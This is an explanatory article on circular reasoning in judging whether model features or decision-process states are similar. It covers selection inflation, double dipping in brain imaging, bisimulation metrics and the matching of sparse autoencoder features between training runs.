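# Circularity in judging whether two model behaviours or internal features are the same

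## How a judgement of similarity becomes circular

Researchers compare artificial neural networks to find out whether they behave alike or have learned the same things internally. They might do this after training a model twice from different random starting points, or when they hope an explanation worked out on a small model will hold for a large one. The result is usually a score. For example, two internal features might have a similarity of 0.8, or two models might give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss.

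To compute such a score, an analyst must first decide which items of the two models to pair and how to measure their similarity. These decisions are often not independent. If an analyst pairs items because they score highly and then reports the high scores as a discovery, the pairing has partly guaranteed the result. In a *circular comparison*, the analyst matches items using the same criterion or data that later serves as evidence of their similarity. Neuroscientists and statisticians have dealt with this problem for years and developed many of the tools for measuring it.

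### What there is to compare

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it using a calculation learned in training, and passes the new list to the next layer. In a language model, the first list represents the words of a text and the last gives probabilities for the next word. The lists in between are the model's *activations*. An analyst who runs N inputs through a network and records the D activations of one layer for each input gets a table with N rows and D columns. Each row holds the layer's response to one input, and each column holds the responses of one unit, or neuron, to all N inputs.

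In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) separate measures that compare such tables from measures that compare only the outputs. They warn that two networks can have similar tables but different outputs, or similar outputs but quite different tables.

Single neurons are often poor units of meaning because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers work with *features* instead. A feature is a direction in the activations (a particular mix of neurons), together with its strength on each input, that the analyst treats as one unit of meaning or computation. Researchers usually find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each SAE feature has a *decoder direction*, the vector it adds to the reconstruction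 when active.

Two features can be compared by their directions or by their patterns of activity. The standard measure for directions is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The standard measure for patterns of activity is *correlation*, which measures whether two features tend to be strong on the same inputs. Correlation is the cosine similarity between the two features' lists of strengths after subtracting each list's average, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) uses this identity to adapt arguments about the largest correlation among many variables to the smallest angle among many random vectors.

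### The two choices

The *similarity criterion* is the measure and threshold the analyst uses to judge whether two items are the same, for instance "a cosine above 0.7". The *matching procedure* is the rule for choosing which item of one model to compare with which item of the other. A simple rule matches each feature in model A to its nearest neighbour in model B, so one feature in B may be matched to many in A. *One-to-one matching* uses each item once and maximises the total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems. Both rules need a measure of similarity, and the most convenient one is the measure already used in the criterion.

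In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is empty until one says in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and owner, so which bags are most alike depends on who compares them and why. Counting shared properties does not remove the need to specify a respect. If every collection of objects counts as a property, then in a world of n objects any two of them share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so by this count no pair is more alike than any other.

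Later work in psychology kept the notion of similarity and answered the objection by listing the properties that count in a given context and weighting each one. This makes a measure precise, but *Similarity* (2010), a post on the website Evolving Thoughts, points out that people learn nothing from it beyond what they put in. The post also describes biologists who grouped organisms by computed similarity and had to pick a cut-off. Bacteriologists tended to choose 70%, while others chose 90%, 95% or even 99%.

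In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues describe the respect in which two neural networks are alike mathematically, as a choice of which changes to a table of activations should make no difference. Most researchers agree that the order of the neurons should not matter. Some also ignore rotations of the whole table, and some ignore any invertible linear transformation, because the next layer could undo it. The survey reports an objection to this last choice, which is that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, all tables of full rank (those in which no row is a combination of the others) count as equivalent. Two unrelated networks would then be judged identical because of the criterion alone.

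### Four kinds of dependence

The clearest case is selection. A matching procedure scores many candidate pairs, and the analyst reports the highest score. Picking the best of many pairs raises the reported score, an effect called *selection inflation*. In the same way, someone who searches ten thousand photographs of strangers for her nearest double will find a striking likeness, but it isn't evidence that the two are related.

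An analyst can also fit an *alignment map*, a function that translates one system's internal states into another's, and adjust it until the translated states match the second system's actual states. The match is then poor evidence that the two systems are alike, because the map was adjusted to produce it.

Circularity can also enter earlier, when the same measure is used to form groups and then to compare them. Suppose a school divides its pupils into two sets by their marks in one maths test, then uses the same marks to show that the sets differ. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a less obvious version. Researchers record neurons before and after some manipulation and find no overall change. They then sort the neurons by their activity beforehand, and now the quiet neurons appear to have become more active and the active ones less so. Noise alone would produce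 this pattern, since a neuron that happened to be quiet in the first measurement will usually be less quiet in the second.

Mutual definition is a different kind of circularity, one that involves no noisy data or inflated score. Suppose two posts in different firms count as equal in rank when they lead to promotions of equal rank. To apply this definition to one pair of posts, you must already have applied it to the pair they lead to.

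Selection, fitting and grouping can each lead to an error of inference when someone reads the score as if the pairing, the map or the groups had been chosen independently. Taking the best match is a good way to find a match, and sets of pupils formed by marks differ in marks by definition. The error is to present either result as a finding about the features or the pupils. The check for a mutual definition is whether exactly one assignment of ranks satisfies all the conditions at once. Some recursive definitions pass, including a well-known one for the states of a decision process.

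### How much similarity noise produces

Selection inflation is easy to calculate when there is no real similarity to find. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates a standard deviation of 0.036 for d = 768. It sets its significance threshold at three standard deviations, about 0.108, because more than 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within that distance of zero.

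For a single pair that the analyst named in advance, this is a sensible bar. Now give one feature 24,576 random directions to choose from, the size of an SAE with 32 features for each of the 768 dimensions. About 33 of them will clear 0.108 by luck, and the best will do a good deal better. In high dimensions the chance that one random cosine exceeds a value t is roughly exp(−dt²/2). Among m candidates, the best one sits near the value of t that only one candidate should reach, which means m × exp(−dt²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives

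best cosine ≈ √(2 ln m / d).

For m = 24,576 and d = 768 this comes to about 0.16. The formula leaves out some smaller terms and slightly overestimates the typical best match, which a fuller calculation puts nearer 0.15. A procedure that finds only noise therefore still gives a similarity well above zero.

Averaging does not remove the effect. If an analyst matches every feature of one SAE to its nearest random direction, the search inflates each score, and therefore the mean, by about the same amount. Searching fewer candidates helps only a little, because the formula uses the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates instead of 24,576, it still gives 0.13.

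For correlations, the vectors have one entry per input, so the number of inputs n replaces d. With 100 inputs, the best match among 24,576 unrelated features has a correlation of about 0.45, and with 1,000,000 inputs, about 0.0045. The figure for 100 inputs is rough, and an exact calculation gives something closer to 0.39. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (2011) explains that the standard law for the largest correlation holds only while the logarithm of the number of variables is small compared with √n. With 100 inputs both are about ten, so this discrepancy is expected.

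Fitting a combination of variables inflates a chance correlation more than picking the best single variable does. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) simulates the largest correlation between one variable and a set of unrelated ones, and finds that it grows with the size of the set. It then allows combinations of any four variables from the set. These include each variable on its own, so the best combination must correlate at least as strongly as the best single variable. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives how large such a maximum gets when the variables are independent, as a threshold for a claimed discovery to exceed.

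More data, then, corrects selection inflation in a correlation. It does not change the figure of 0.16 for cosines between random directions, because d there is the width of the model, not the sample size. Nor can more data fix a criterion that measures the wrong thing. Two features might both be strongly active on the first word of every document, while elsewhere one responds to legal language and the other to cookery. Over a million inputs their correlation might be 0.6, more than a hundred times what noise would give, and another million inputs would not change it. An analyst who claimed on this basis that the features have the same meaning would be wrong, even though the estimate of the correlation is very precise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in research on the insides of models, similarly distinguishes estimation error, which standard statistical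 practice can handle, from a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists call this problem *double dipping*. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines it as using the same data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. A brain scanner typically measures activity in about 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels, and a paper reports on a small fraction of them.

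Their main demonstration starts from a real experiment in which people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select the voxels in one brain region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They split the data only after this selection, training a decoder on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The decoder could tell which task a person was doing, and which category of object they were seeing, more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The researchers then put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results.

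The researchers had chosen voxels using all the data before dividing it in half, so they kept voxels in which the two halves agreed by chance. When they chose voxels without looking at the test data, decoding accuracy for the random numbers fell to 50%, the level expected by chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which showed that the original finding was an artefact. Accuracy for the object category dropped to about 75% but stayed significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

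Strict selection does not prevent the bias. In another study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region by contrasting A with D, with a proper correction for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the same data. At the 5% level, a correct test should find a difference in about 5 of 100 runs, but theirs found a difference in 20 of 100. The region was real, but noise had added some voxels at its edge and excluded others, favouring voxels where the response to A happened to look strong.

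Their remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another, independent part. In cross-validation, where each part is used for measurement in turn, the analyst must repeat the selection each time. The analyst can also select by something unrelated to the result, such as anatomy. They checked 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one analysis with this fault, though they did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong.

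Researchers disagree about how much damage circularity does. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) gives separate answers from five researchers who had taken part in the debate. Thomas Nichols, a statistician, thought that circularity produced few false positives but many exaggerated effects, and pointed out that the exaggeration shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows. The same applies to features in 768 dimensions, where selection adds very little to a cosine of 0.95 but may account for most of a cosine of 0.2.

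### Null baselines and independent tests

A *null baseline* is the score that the whole procedure, including the matching step, gives when no real correspondence exists. An analyst who compares a best match of 0.2 with the average random pair, which scores zero, has used the wrong baseline, because that average leaves out the matching step. The right baseline against random directions is about 0.16.

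Even that may be too lenient, because the activations of real networks are not spread evenly in all directions, so unrelated features can have higher cosines than random vectors do. A stricter baseline runs the full analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning it, and found "active" voxels using standard methods of the time. The paper gives a small example using an untrained copy of the language model BERT. When the model processes 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlate with whether the review is positive at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of components tested should remove these correlations. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects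 that are large relative to chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

Milder kinds of randomisation, such as scrambling one block of the network or using a half-trained copy, help answer different questions. For instance, a half-trained copy can show whether a match was already there early in training.

An *independent test* checks a match with a measurement that played no part in choosing it. Held-out data alone does not make a test independent, because the criterion stays the same and keeps any faults it had. Suppose an analyst matches features by their correlation on one set of texts, keeps the pairs fixed, and recomputes the correlation on another set. This removes selection inflation and is well worth doing, but the legal feature and the cookery feature would still pass, since new documents also have first words. A better check would switch each feature off in its own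 model and compare the effects on the outputs.

When the judgement is about groups, held-out data may not even deal with the noise. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated points from pure noise, used an algorithm to sort them into three clusters, and tested whether the averages of two clusters differed. Across 2,000 such data sets, the standard test found differences far too often. They then formed the clusters on one half of the data and tested on the other half, and the test did just as badly. This is because the new points must be assigned to clusters before the test, and the assignment uses the same measurements that the test then compares.

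Their solution keeps all the data and calculates how often a difference at least this large would appear if the true averages were equal, counting only data sets that would have produced the same clusters. This works, but it loses some statistical power and requires assumptions about the noise. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) uses the same idea with a randomized clustering algorithm.

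How independent the data must be depends on the claim. In the 2010 exchange, Nichols held that two halves of one person's scans are not independent evidence about people in general, because whatever is peculiar to that person appears in both halves. Similarly, new inputs can support a claim about the two trained models being compared, but a claim that training tends to produce a certain feature needs new training runs.

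## States of a decision process whose similarity is defined by itself

In the earlier example of two firms, posts were equal in rank if they led to promotions to posts of equal rank. Computer scientists use a definition of the same form, called *bisimulation*, to decide when two states of a system behave alike. As with the ranks, the main question is whether the definition has exactly one solution.

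### States that behave alike

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states. Many states differ in ways irrelevant to the task. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a robot pouring coffee, which should act the same way whatever the colour of the walls.

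Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states. The word appears in its own definition, so it isn't obvious that the definition determines which states are bisimilar.

The idea comes partly from the study of interacting programs, although according to *Origins of Bisimulation and Coinduction*, researchers in modal logic and set theory discovered it independently. *An Introduction to Bisimulation and Coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2012) introduces it with two vending machines. At the first, a customer pays and then chooses tea or coffee. At the second, paying puts the machine at random into a state where only one of the two buttons works. Both machines allow the same sequences of events, but a customer who wants tea may get stuck at the second. To tell the machines apart, an observer has to compare the states they are in after payment.

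Sangiorgi avoids the circularity by first defining a property of lists of pairs of states. A list is a bisimulation if, for every pair on it, each step from either state has a matching step from the other, and the two resulting states are also a pair on the list. Checking a given list is not circular, but many lists pass. The empty list passes because it has no pairs that could fail. If two lists pass, so does the combined list, because it still contains the pairs that each pair's steps lead to. Combining every list that passes therefore gives a single largest bisimulation, and two states are bisimilar if they are a pair on it.

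*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) uses a version for decision processes that sorts states into groups. Every state is at least equivalent to itself, which rules out the empty list, but there can still be several solutions. For example, suppose two states earn the same reward and each leads only back to itself. They can share a group, because both earn the same reward and stay in that group. Separate groups also pass the test, because each state then leads to a different group. Under the largest solution, the two states count as equivalent.

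An algorithm can find this solution by starting with all states in one group and splitting a group whenever two members differ in reward or in their probability of moving to some group. It stops when no group needs splitting. Because it separates states only when necessary, it ends with the largest bisimulation.

### A distance computed with itself

Exact equivalence is too strict for most purposes. If one state leads to a reward with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, they are not bisimilar, even though an agent could safely treat them as the same. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no judgement with a distance. In a common form of their definition, the distance between states s and t is

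d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × W_d(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ]

Here r is the reward and P gives the probabilities of the next states. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later differences count for less.

W_d is the *Wasserstein distance* between two sets of next-state probabilities. One set can be turned into the other by moving probability between states. Each unit of probability moved from state u to state v adds d(u, v) to a total, and W_d is the smallest total that completes the change.

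Such a plan, known as a *coupling*, is a matching procedure because it determines which next states of s to compare with which next states of t. Suppose s leads to u₁ or u₂ with equal probability, and t leads to v₁ or v₂. The similarity criterion d determines whether the plan with the smallest expected distance pairs u₁ with v₁ or with v₂, but d(s, t) itself depends on that plan. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this mutual dependence is part of the definition. An analyst who evaluated the plans with a fixed outside distance would get a different quantity.

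### Why a discount below 1 gives one answer

The calculation starts with a guess, which can be any table of finite distances between states, and uses the right-hand side of the equation to produce a new table. Two people might start with different guesses whose distances differ by at most 10 for any pair of states.

The reward differences are the same for both people, so they add nothing to the disagreement. The plan with the lowest transport cost under the first table can also be evaluated with the second. This raises its transport cost by at most 10, because the plan moves a total probability of 1 and the increase per unit is at most 10. The lowest transport cost under the second table cannot be higher than this plan's. The same argument works with the tables swapped, so the two lowest transport costs differ by at most 10. With a discount of 0.9, the disagreement is then at most 9, and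 taking the maximum over actions cannot increase it.

Each update therefore reduces the largest possible disagreement by a tenth, to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. It cannot have two different solutions, because an update leaves every solution unchanged. The gap between the two would have to stay the same and also shrink to 0.9 of its size or less, which is possible only if the gap is zero. A solution exists because successive tables from any starting guess also get closer together and settle on a limit.

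Ferns and colleagues gave a different proof that a solution exists. They started from a table of zeros, showed that the updates never lower a distance, and proved that the limit is the smallest solution. Choosing the smallest solution corresponds to choosing the largest bisimulation, because the smallest solution has the most pairs of states at distance zero.

In a simple example, two states each lead only back to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 and a discount of 0.9. Only one coupling is possible, so the equation becomes d = 0.2 + 0.9d, which gives d = 2. Updates from a guess of 0 give 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542, while updates from a guess of 10 give 9.2, 8.48 and 7.832, and both sequences approach 2. An agent that stays forever in the first state collects a discounted total of 10, and one that stays in the second collects 8, so the distance equals the difference in the states' values. Ferns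 and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance is an upper limit on such differences. They also multiply the reward term by a constant, typically 1 − γ, which would reduce the distance in this example from 2 to 0.2.

If the rewards are equal and the discount is 0.9, the equation is d = 0.9d, and the only solution is 0. With a discount of 1 it becomes d = d, which every number satisfies. The definition has the same form but no longer gives any information about how far apart the states are. If the rewards differ by 0.2 and the discount is 1, the equation is d = 0.2 + d, which no finite number satisfies.

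In *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026) recover a single answer at a discount of 1 by treating the distance as the outcome of a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there. A matcher answers with an action in the other state (the same action, in the original metric) and chooses the coupling of the next states. The difference between the two rewards is added to a running total, which the challenger tries to maximise and the matcher tries to minimise, and play continues from the next pair of states. The distance is the total when both play as well as possible.

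This total is always well defined and equals the smallest solution of the equation. Two self-looping states with equal rewards therefore have a distance of 0, while two with rewards of 1 and 0.8 have an infinite distance because the difference of 0.2 is added at every step. Zurek and colleagues construct a process in which the agent can get from any state to any other, yet all distances between different states are infinite, even when the matcher may answer with any action. The challenger keeps switching which of the two states to control, so the pair never reaches a common state.

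The self-reference is convenient but unnecessary. For two processes with fixed policies (rules for choosing actions), *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) defines the same distance by considering every way of running them side by side in which neither run depends on the other's future. The distance is the smallest expected difference in reward, accumulated over the runs, among all these ways.

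The matching can also be made independent of the criterion, but this changes the result. The MICo distance, which Zurek and colleagues review, draws the two next states independently instead of finding the matching with the smallest average distance. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to either of the two self-looping states above. Two independent draws land on different states half the time, so this state's MICo distance from itself is 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, compared with 0 under the bisimulation metric.

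### Comparing actions instead of rewards

The equation needs a term that does not depend on d, and in the bisimulation metric this is the difference in reward. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with the difference between the optimal policies in the two states. Their *policy similarity metric* is

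d(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ × W_d(P*(x), P*(y))

where π* is the optimal policy and P* gives the next states under it. When the actions are discrete, DIST is 0 if the two policies choose every action with equal probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. The contraction argument works as before, so for a discount below 1 there is one solution.

They give an example of two short tasks that require the same two actions in the same order but pay different rewards. Suppose the first task pays 1 per correct action, the second pays 3, and the discount is 0.9. When both agents follow the optimal policy, the reward-based distance between the two starting states is 3.8. The distance from the start of the first task to the second step of the second task is only 2.9, so the reward-based metric matches the wrong steps. The policy similarity metric puts the two starting states at distance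 0.

Their main experiment used a simple video game in which an agent moves right and must jump over an obstacle at the correct moment. Combining 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights gives 286 tasks. The researchers trained the agent on 18 of them and tested it on the other 268. They computed the metric from optimal play on the training tasks and trained a network to imitate that play. At the same time, the network learned to give similar internal representations to states the metric matched and different ones to the rest.

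The training tasks were spread out ("wide"), bunched together ("narrow") or chosen at random. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over 100 runs, with randomly altered images added to the training data in every case.

| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images only | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| With a reward-based bisimulation metric | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
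| With the policy similarity metric | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

Success on unseen tasks was not used to match the states, so it is a fairly independent test of the matches. It is not fully independent, mainly because the researchers tuned their settings on 54 unseen tasks from the wide arrangement. Without the altered images, the new metric still did best on the wide and random arrangements, but on the narrow one it solved 9.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than ordinary regularisation (10.2%).

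The gain also did not come from the metric alone. When the researchers trained the network to reproduce the exact distances instead of just separating matches from non-matches, it solved 17.5% of tasks on the wide arrangement with the policy similarity metric and 41.4% with the reward-based one.

The uniqueness proof does not address another dependence. Agarwal and colleagues prove that an agent can safely copy its actions from the nearest matching state if the distance is small enough. But computing the distance to a state in a new task requires knowing the optimal policy for that task, which the agent was supposed to learn. They avoid this by computing distances only between training tasks and relying on the network to generalise.

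Approximate policies can also be good enough for computing the metric. In the jumping game, the method worked almost as well when the metric came from policies that chose the wrong action 40% of the time. In a harder test, simulated robots had to ignore videos playing in the background, and the metric came from policies learned in an earlier round of training instead of optimal ones. On 30 unseen videos, a walking robot scored an average of 829 with the metric, compared with 709 for an agent that started from the same earlier policies but did not use it.

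### Learned distances and collapse

When states are images, computing an exact distance for every pair is impractical. Deep Bisimulation for Control, a method from 2021, trains a network to encode states so that the distances between the encodings approximately satisfy the bisimulation equation. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong point out that the method departs from the conditions of the uniqueness proofs in three ways. It uses a different version of the Wasserstein distance, it measures distances between encodings differently on the two sides of the equation, and it predicts next states with a learned model instead of using the true probabilities.

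A more basic problem arises when rewards are rare. If the agent has not yet found any, every observed reward difference is zero, and the only solution to the equation puts all states at distance zero. The contraction argument still holds, but the rewards seen so far contain no information to distinguish the states. A network that gives every state the same encoding fits this solution perfectly, so the training error doesn't reveal the problem. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this *collapse*, and also describe the opposite failure, in which the encodings grow too large.

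They limit the size of the encodings to prevent the second failure. To prevent collapse, they add a reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, and they train the encodings so that the action leading from one state to the next can be inferred from them. Both additions supply information beyond the task's rewards. In their experiments, the method coped better with rare rewards and solved some control tasks with visual distractions where earlier methods failed.

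*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists collapse and explosion as weaknesses of Deep Bisimulation for Control. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) adds differences in predicted reward so that the distances do not all fall to zero when actual rewards are rare. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual reward difference is too imprecise to distinguish some situations. They also object to fixing the relative weight of rewards and next states in advance, so they let it change during training.

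### What the anchor leaves undecided

Rewards and actions each give the definition a basis outside itself, but they can lead to opposite answers. In the jumping game, the reward-based metric gives a distance of zero to states that are equally far from the start, even when the obstacles are in different places and the agent should jump in only one of the states. The policy similarity metric avoids this error, but it gives two states a distance of zero whenever the same actions are optimal in them and in the states that follow, even if a mistake loses a thousand times more reward in one than in the other.

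The analyst also chooses the discount. With a discount of 0.9, a difference 20 steps ahead counts for about 12% of an immediate one, and with 0.99 it counts for about 82%. The analyst must also decide whether actions with different names can match. The lax bisimulation metric, a variant that Zurek and colleagues also review, allows this. It treats a maze and its mirror image as identical, because a left turn in one can match a right turn in the other. The policy similarity metric puts them far apart. The contraction argument shows that each of these definitions has one solution when the discount is below 1, but that is not a reason to prefer one definition to another. The mazes are different to someone who wants to copy a policy from one to the other without relabelling the actions, but the same to someone who only wants to know how much reward each offers.

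## SAE features matched between two training runs

Researchers pair the features of two sparse autoencoders by a similarity score and then usually report the same score as the result. The distances between states in a decision process also depend on each other, but a single equation determines them all when the discount is below 1. Feature matching has no such equation to determine which features correspond.

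### One number for two jobs

In the standard experiment, a researcher trains two SAEs on the same model activations and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If the features belong to the model and not to one training run, both SAEs should find them. But an SAE's features come in no particular order. Feature 12 of one SAE might be feature 30,000 of the other, so the researcher has to pair them up before comparing them. Researchers usually match features one-to-one by decoder cosine, then report the cosines of the matched pairs.

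The same cosine is therefore used both to choose each feature's partner and to judge the match. This matters little for high scores, because a search through random directions does not produce a pair at 0.9. A more serious problem is that comparing decoder directions ignores which inputs activate each feature. Two features can add the same vector to the reconstruction on entirely different inputs and still get a perfect score.

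### Counting the features that recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared features by both their decoder directions and their *encoder directions*. A feature's encoder direction is a vector that determines how strongly the feature responds to a given activation. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

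The encoder cosine is not fully independent of the decoder cosine, because training adjusts a feature's encoder and decoder directions together, and in many SAEs they start out identical. Paulo and Belrose found a strong correlation between the two cosines. They also chose their rule after seeing the cosines for this pair of SAEs fall into a high group and a low group, although they then applied it to many other SAEs.

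In Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs of about 131,000 features each had only 30% of their features in common. Longer training raised the share, while adding features lowered it. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

They also checked whether the result depended on one-to-one matching by comparing it with the method used in earlier work, which matched each feature to its nearest neighbour. Both methods gave the same cosine for the great majority of features, and the proportion of shared features hardly changed. Where the nearest neighbour was closer than the one-to-one partner, the one-to-one matching had paired that neighbour with another feature.

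The criterion for a match affects the result far more than the matching procedure does. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained small SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of features had a neighbour in another run with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% of features in the same SAEs met the stricter rule that also involves the encoder.

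Jedryszek and Crook's main result shows that the denominator also matters. When they added a penalty on large weights while training SAEs on a small language model, the proportion of shared features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But this proportion counts only live features, and the penalty killed most features. In the setup they studied most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. The number of shared features would therefore have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the one in the percentages. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the SAE being smaller.

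Features can also match because their SAEs had the same starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, began from the same random seed. They think an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of those models probably depended on the shared seed.

### Averaging over all the pairs

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider the pessimism about SAE features premature and want researchers to report consistency between runs as a matter of routine. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with n features each, it is

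PW-MCC(A, B) = max over one-to-one matchings of [ (1/n) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| ]

where the sum runs over the matched decoder directions aᵢ and bⱼ. The double use of the cosine is part of the definition here, since the score is the highest average that any matching can reach.

The researchers compared several SAE designs on Pythia 160M. For each design, they tried a range of settings and kept the one with the highest consistency score (PW-MCC) over three runs. The best scores, about 0.80, came from a close variant of the *TopK* SAE and from the TopK SAE itself, which keeps only the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Choosing settings this way fits the researchers' aim of showing that high consistency is attainable, but it means that the 0.80 was measured on SAEs tuned for consistency.

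The figure is consistent with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found. The two groups' SAEs differed in size, amount of training and the part of the model they were trained on, and an average also measures something different from a count. If 80% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 20% had a cosine of 0.2, the average would be 0.80 even though a fifth of the features had no real counterpart. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues examined, about 17% of matched pairs had a cosine below 0.58.

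The absolute value in the formula gives a perfect score to two features that point in opposite directions. This makes sense for methods in which a feature's strength can be negative. But in an SAE the strength is normally zero or positive, so the two features would push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

Song and colleagues tested whether agreement between runs indicates that the features are real by generating data from features they had made up. In the simplest test, each data point combined 3 of 16 random directions in a space of 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 16 features recovered the true directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.97. Standard SAEs, which penalise the total strength of the active features instead of limiting their number, reached 0.63. For both types, the average cosine between runs ended up close to the average cosine with the true directions.

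The figure of 0.63 needs a null baseline. With so few dimensions, the nearest of 16 random directions to a given direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with it. One-to-one matching would lower this somewhat, so the standard SAEs may have done little better than chance.

The two scores diverged when the SAE had more features than the data. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, the score against the truth was 0.95, but the score between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that the SAE can learn several acceptable versions of the same true feature, and that each run can keep different ones. The gap also arises partly because the score against the truth uses only the 80 learned features that match best, whereas the score between runs includes all 160. Agreement between runs can therefore be low even when both SAEs have found every true feature.

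In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that something similar could be true of real models. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed but very large set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to hold the whole set still recovers the atomic features that are most common in its training data. Two SAEs could then differ in many features even though the atomic features exist.

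The theory predicts that features from a small SAE will reappear in larger ones. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with around 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. The baseline, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%, so matches across different texts are not automatic.

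Seed-to-seed comparisons also fit the idea that common features are easier to recover. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. But the same rise would occur if SAEs had too few examples of rare features to learn them reliably, whether or not the common features are atomic.

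### Whether explanations can confirm a match

Researchers often ask a language model to write a short explanation of a feature, based on passages in which the feature is active. Song and colleagues obtained explanations of both features in each matched pair and asked a language model to rate how similar the explanations were in meaning, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine of about 0.1, 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.3 for higher cosines. Each average covers 20 pairs.

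These ratings contain information that the decoder cosine lacks. If two features have the same decoder direction but are active on different texts, their explanations should differ, so the ratings could expose a false match. The ratings are much less useful for detecting a fault that both SAEs share. Both SAEs were trained on the same activations, and the same kind of language model explains their features and will tend to miss the same things in both. An explanation such as "punctuation marks" could also fit many features that behave differently.

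The ratings also don't help much in choosing a threshold. The highest group contains 83% of all the pairs and starts at a cosine of 0.58, so it includes both pairs that pass the 0.7 rule and pairs that fail it.

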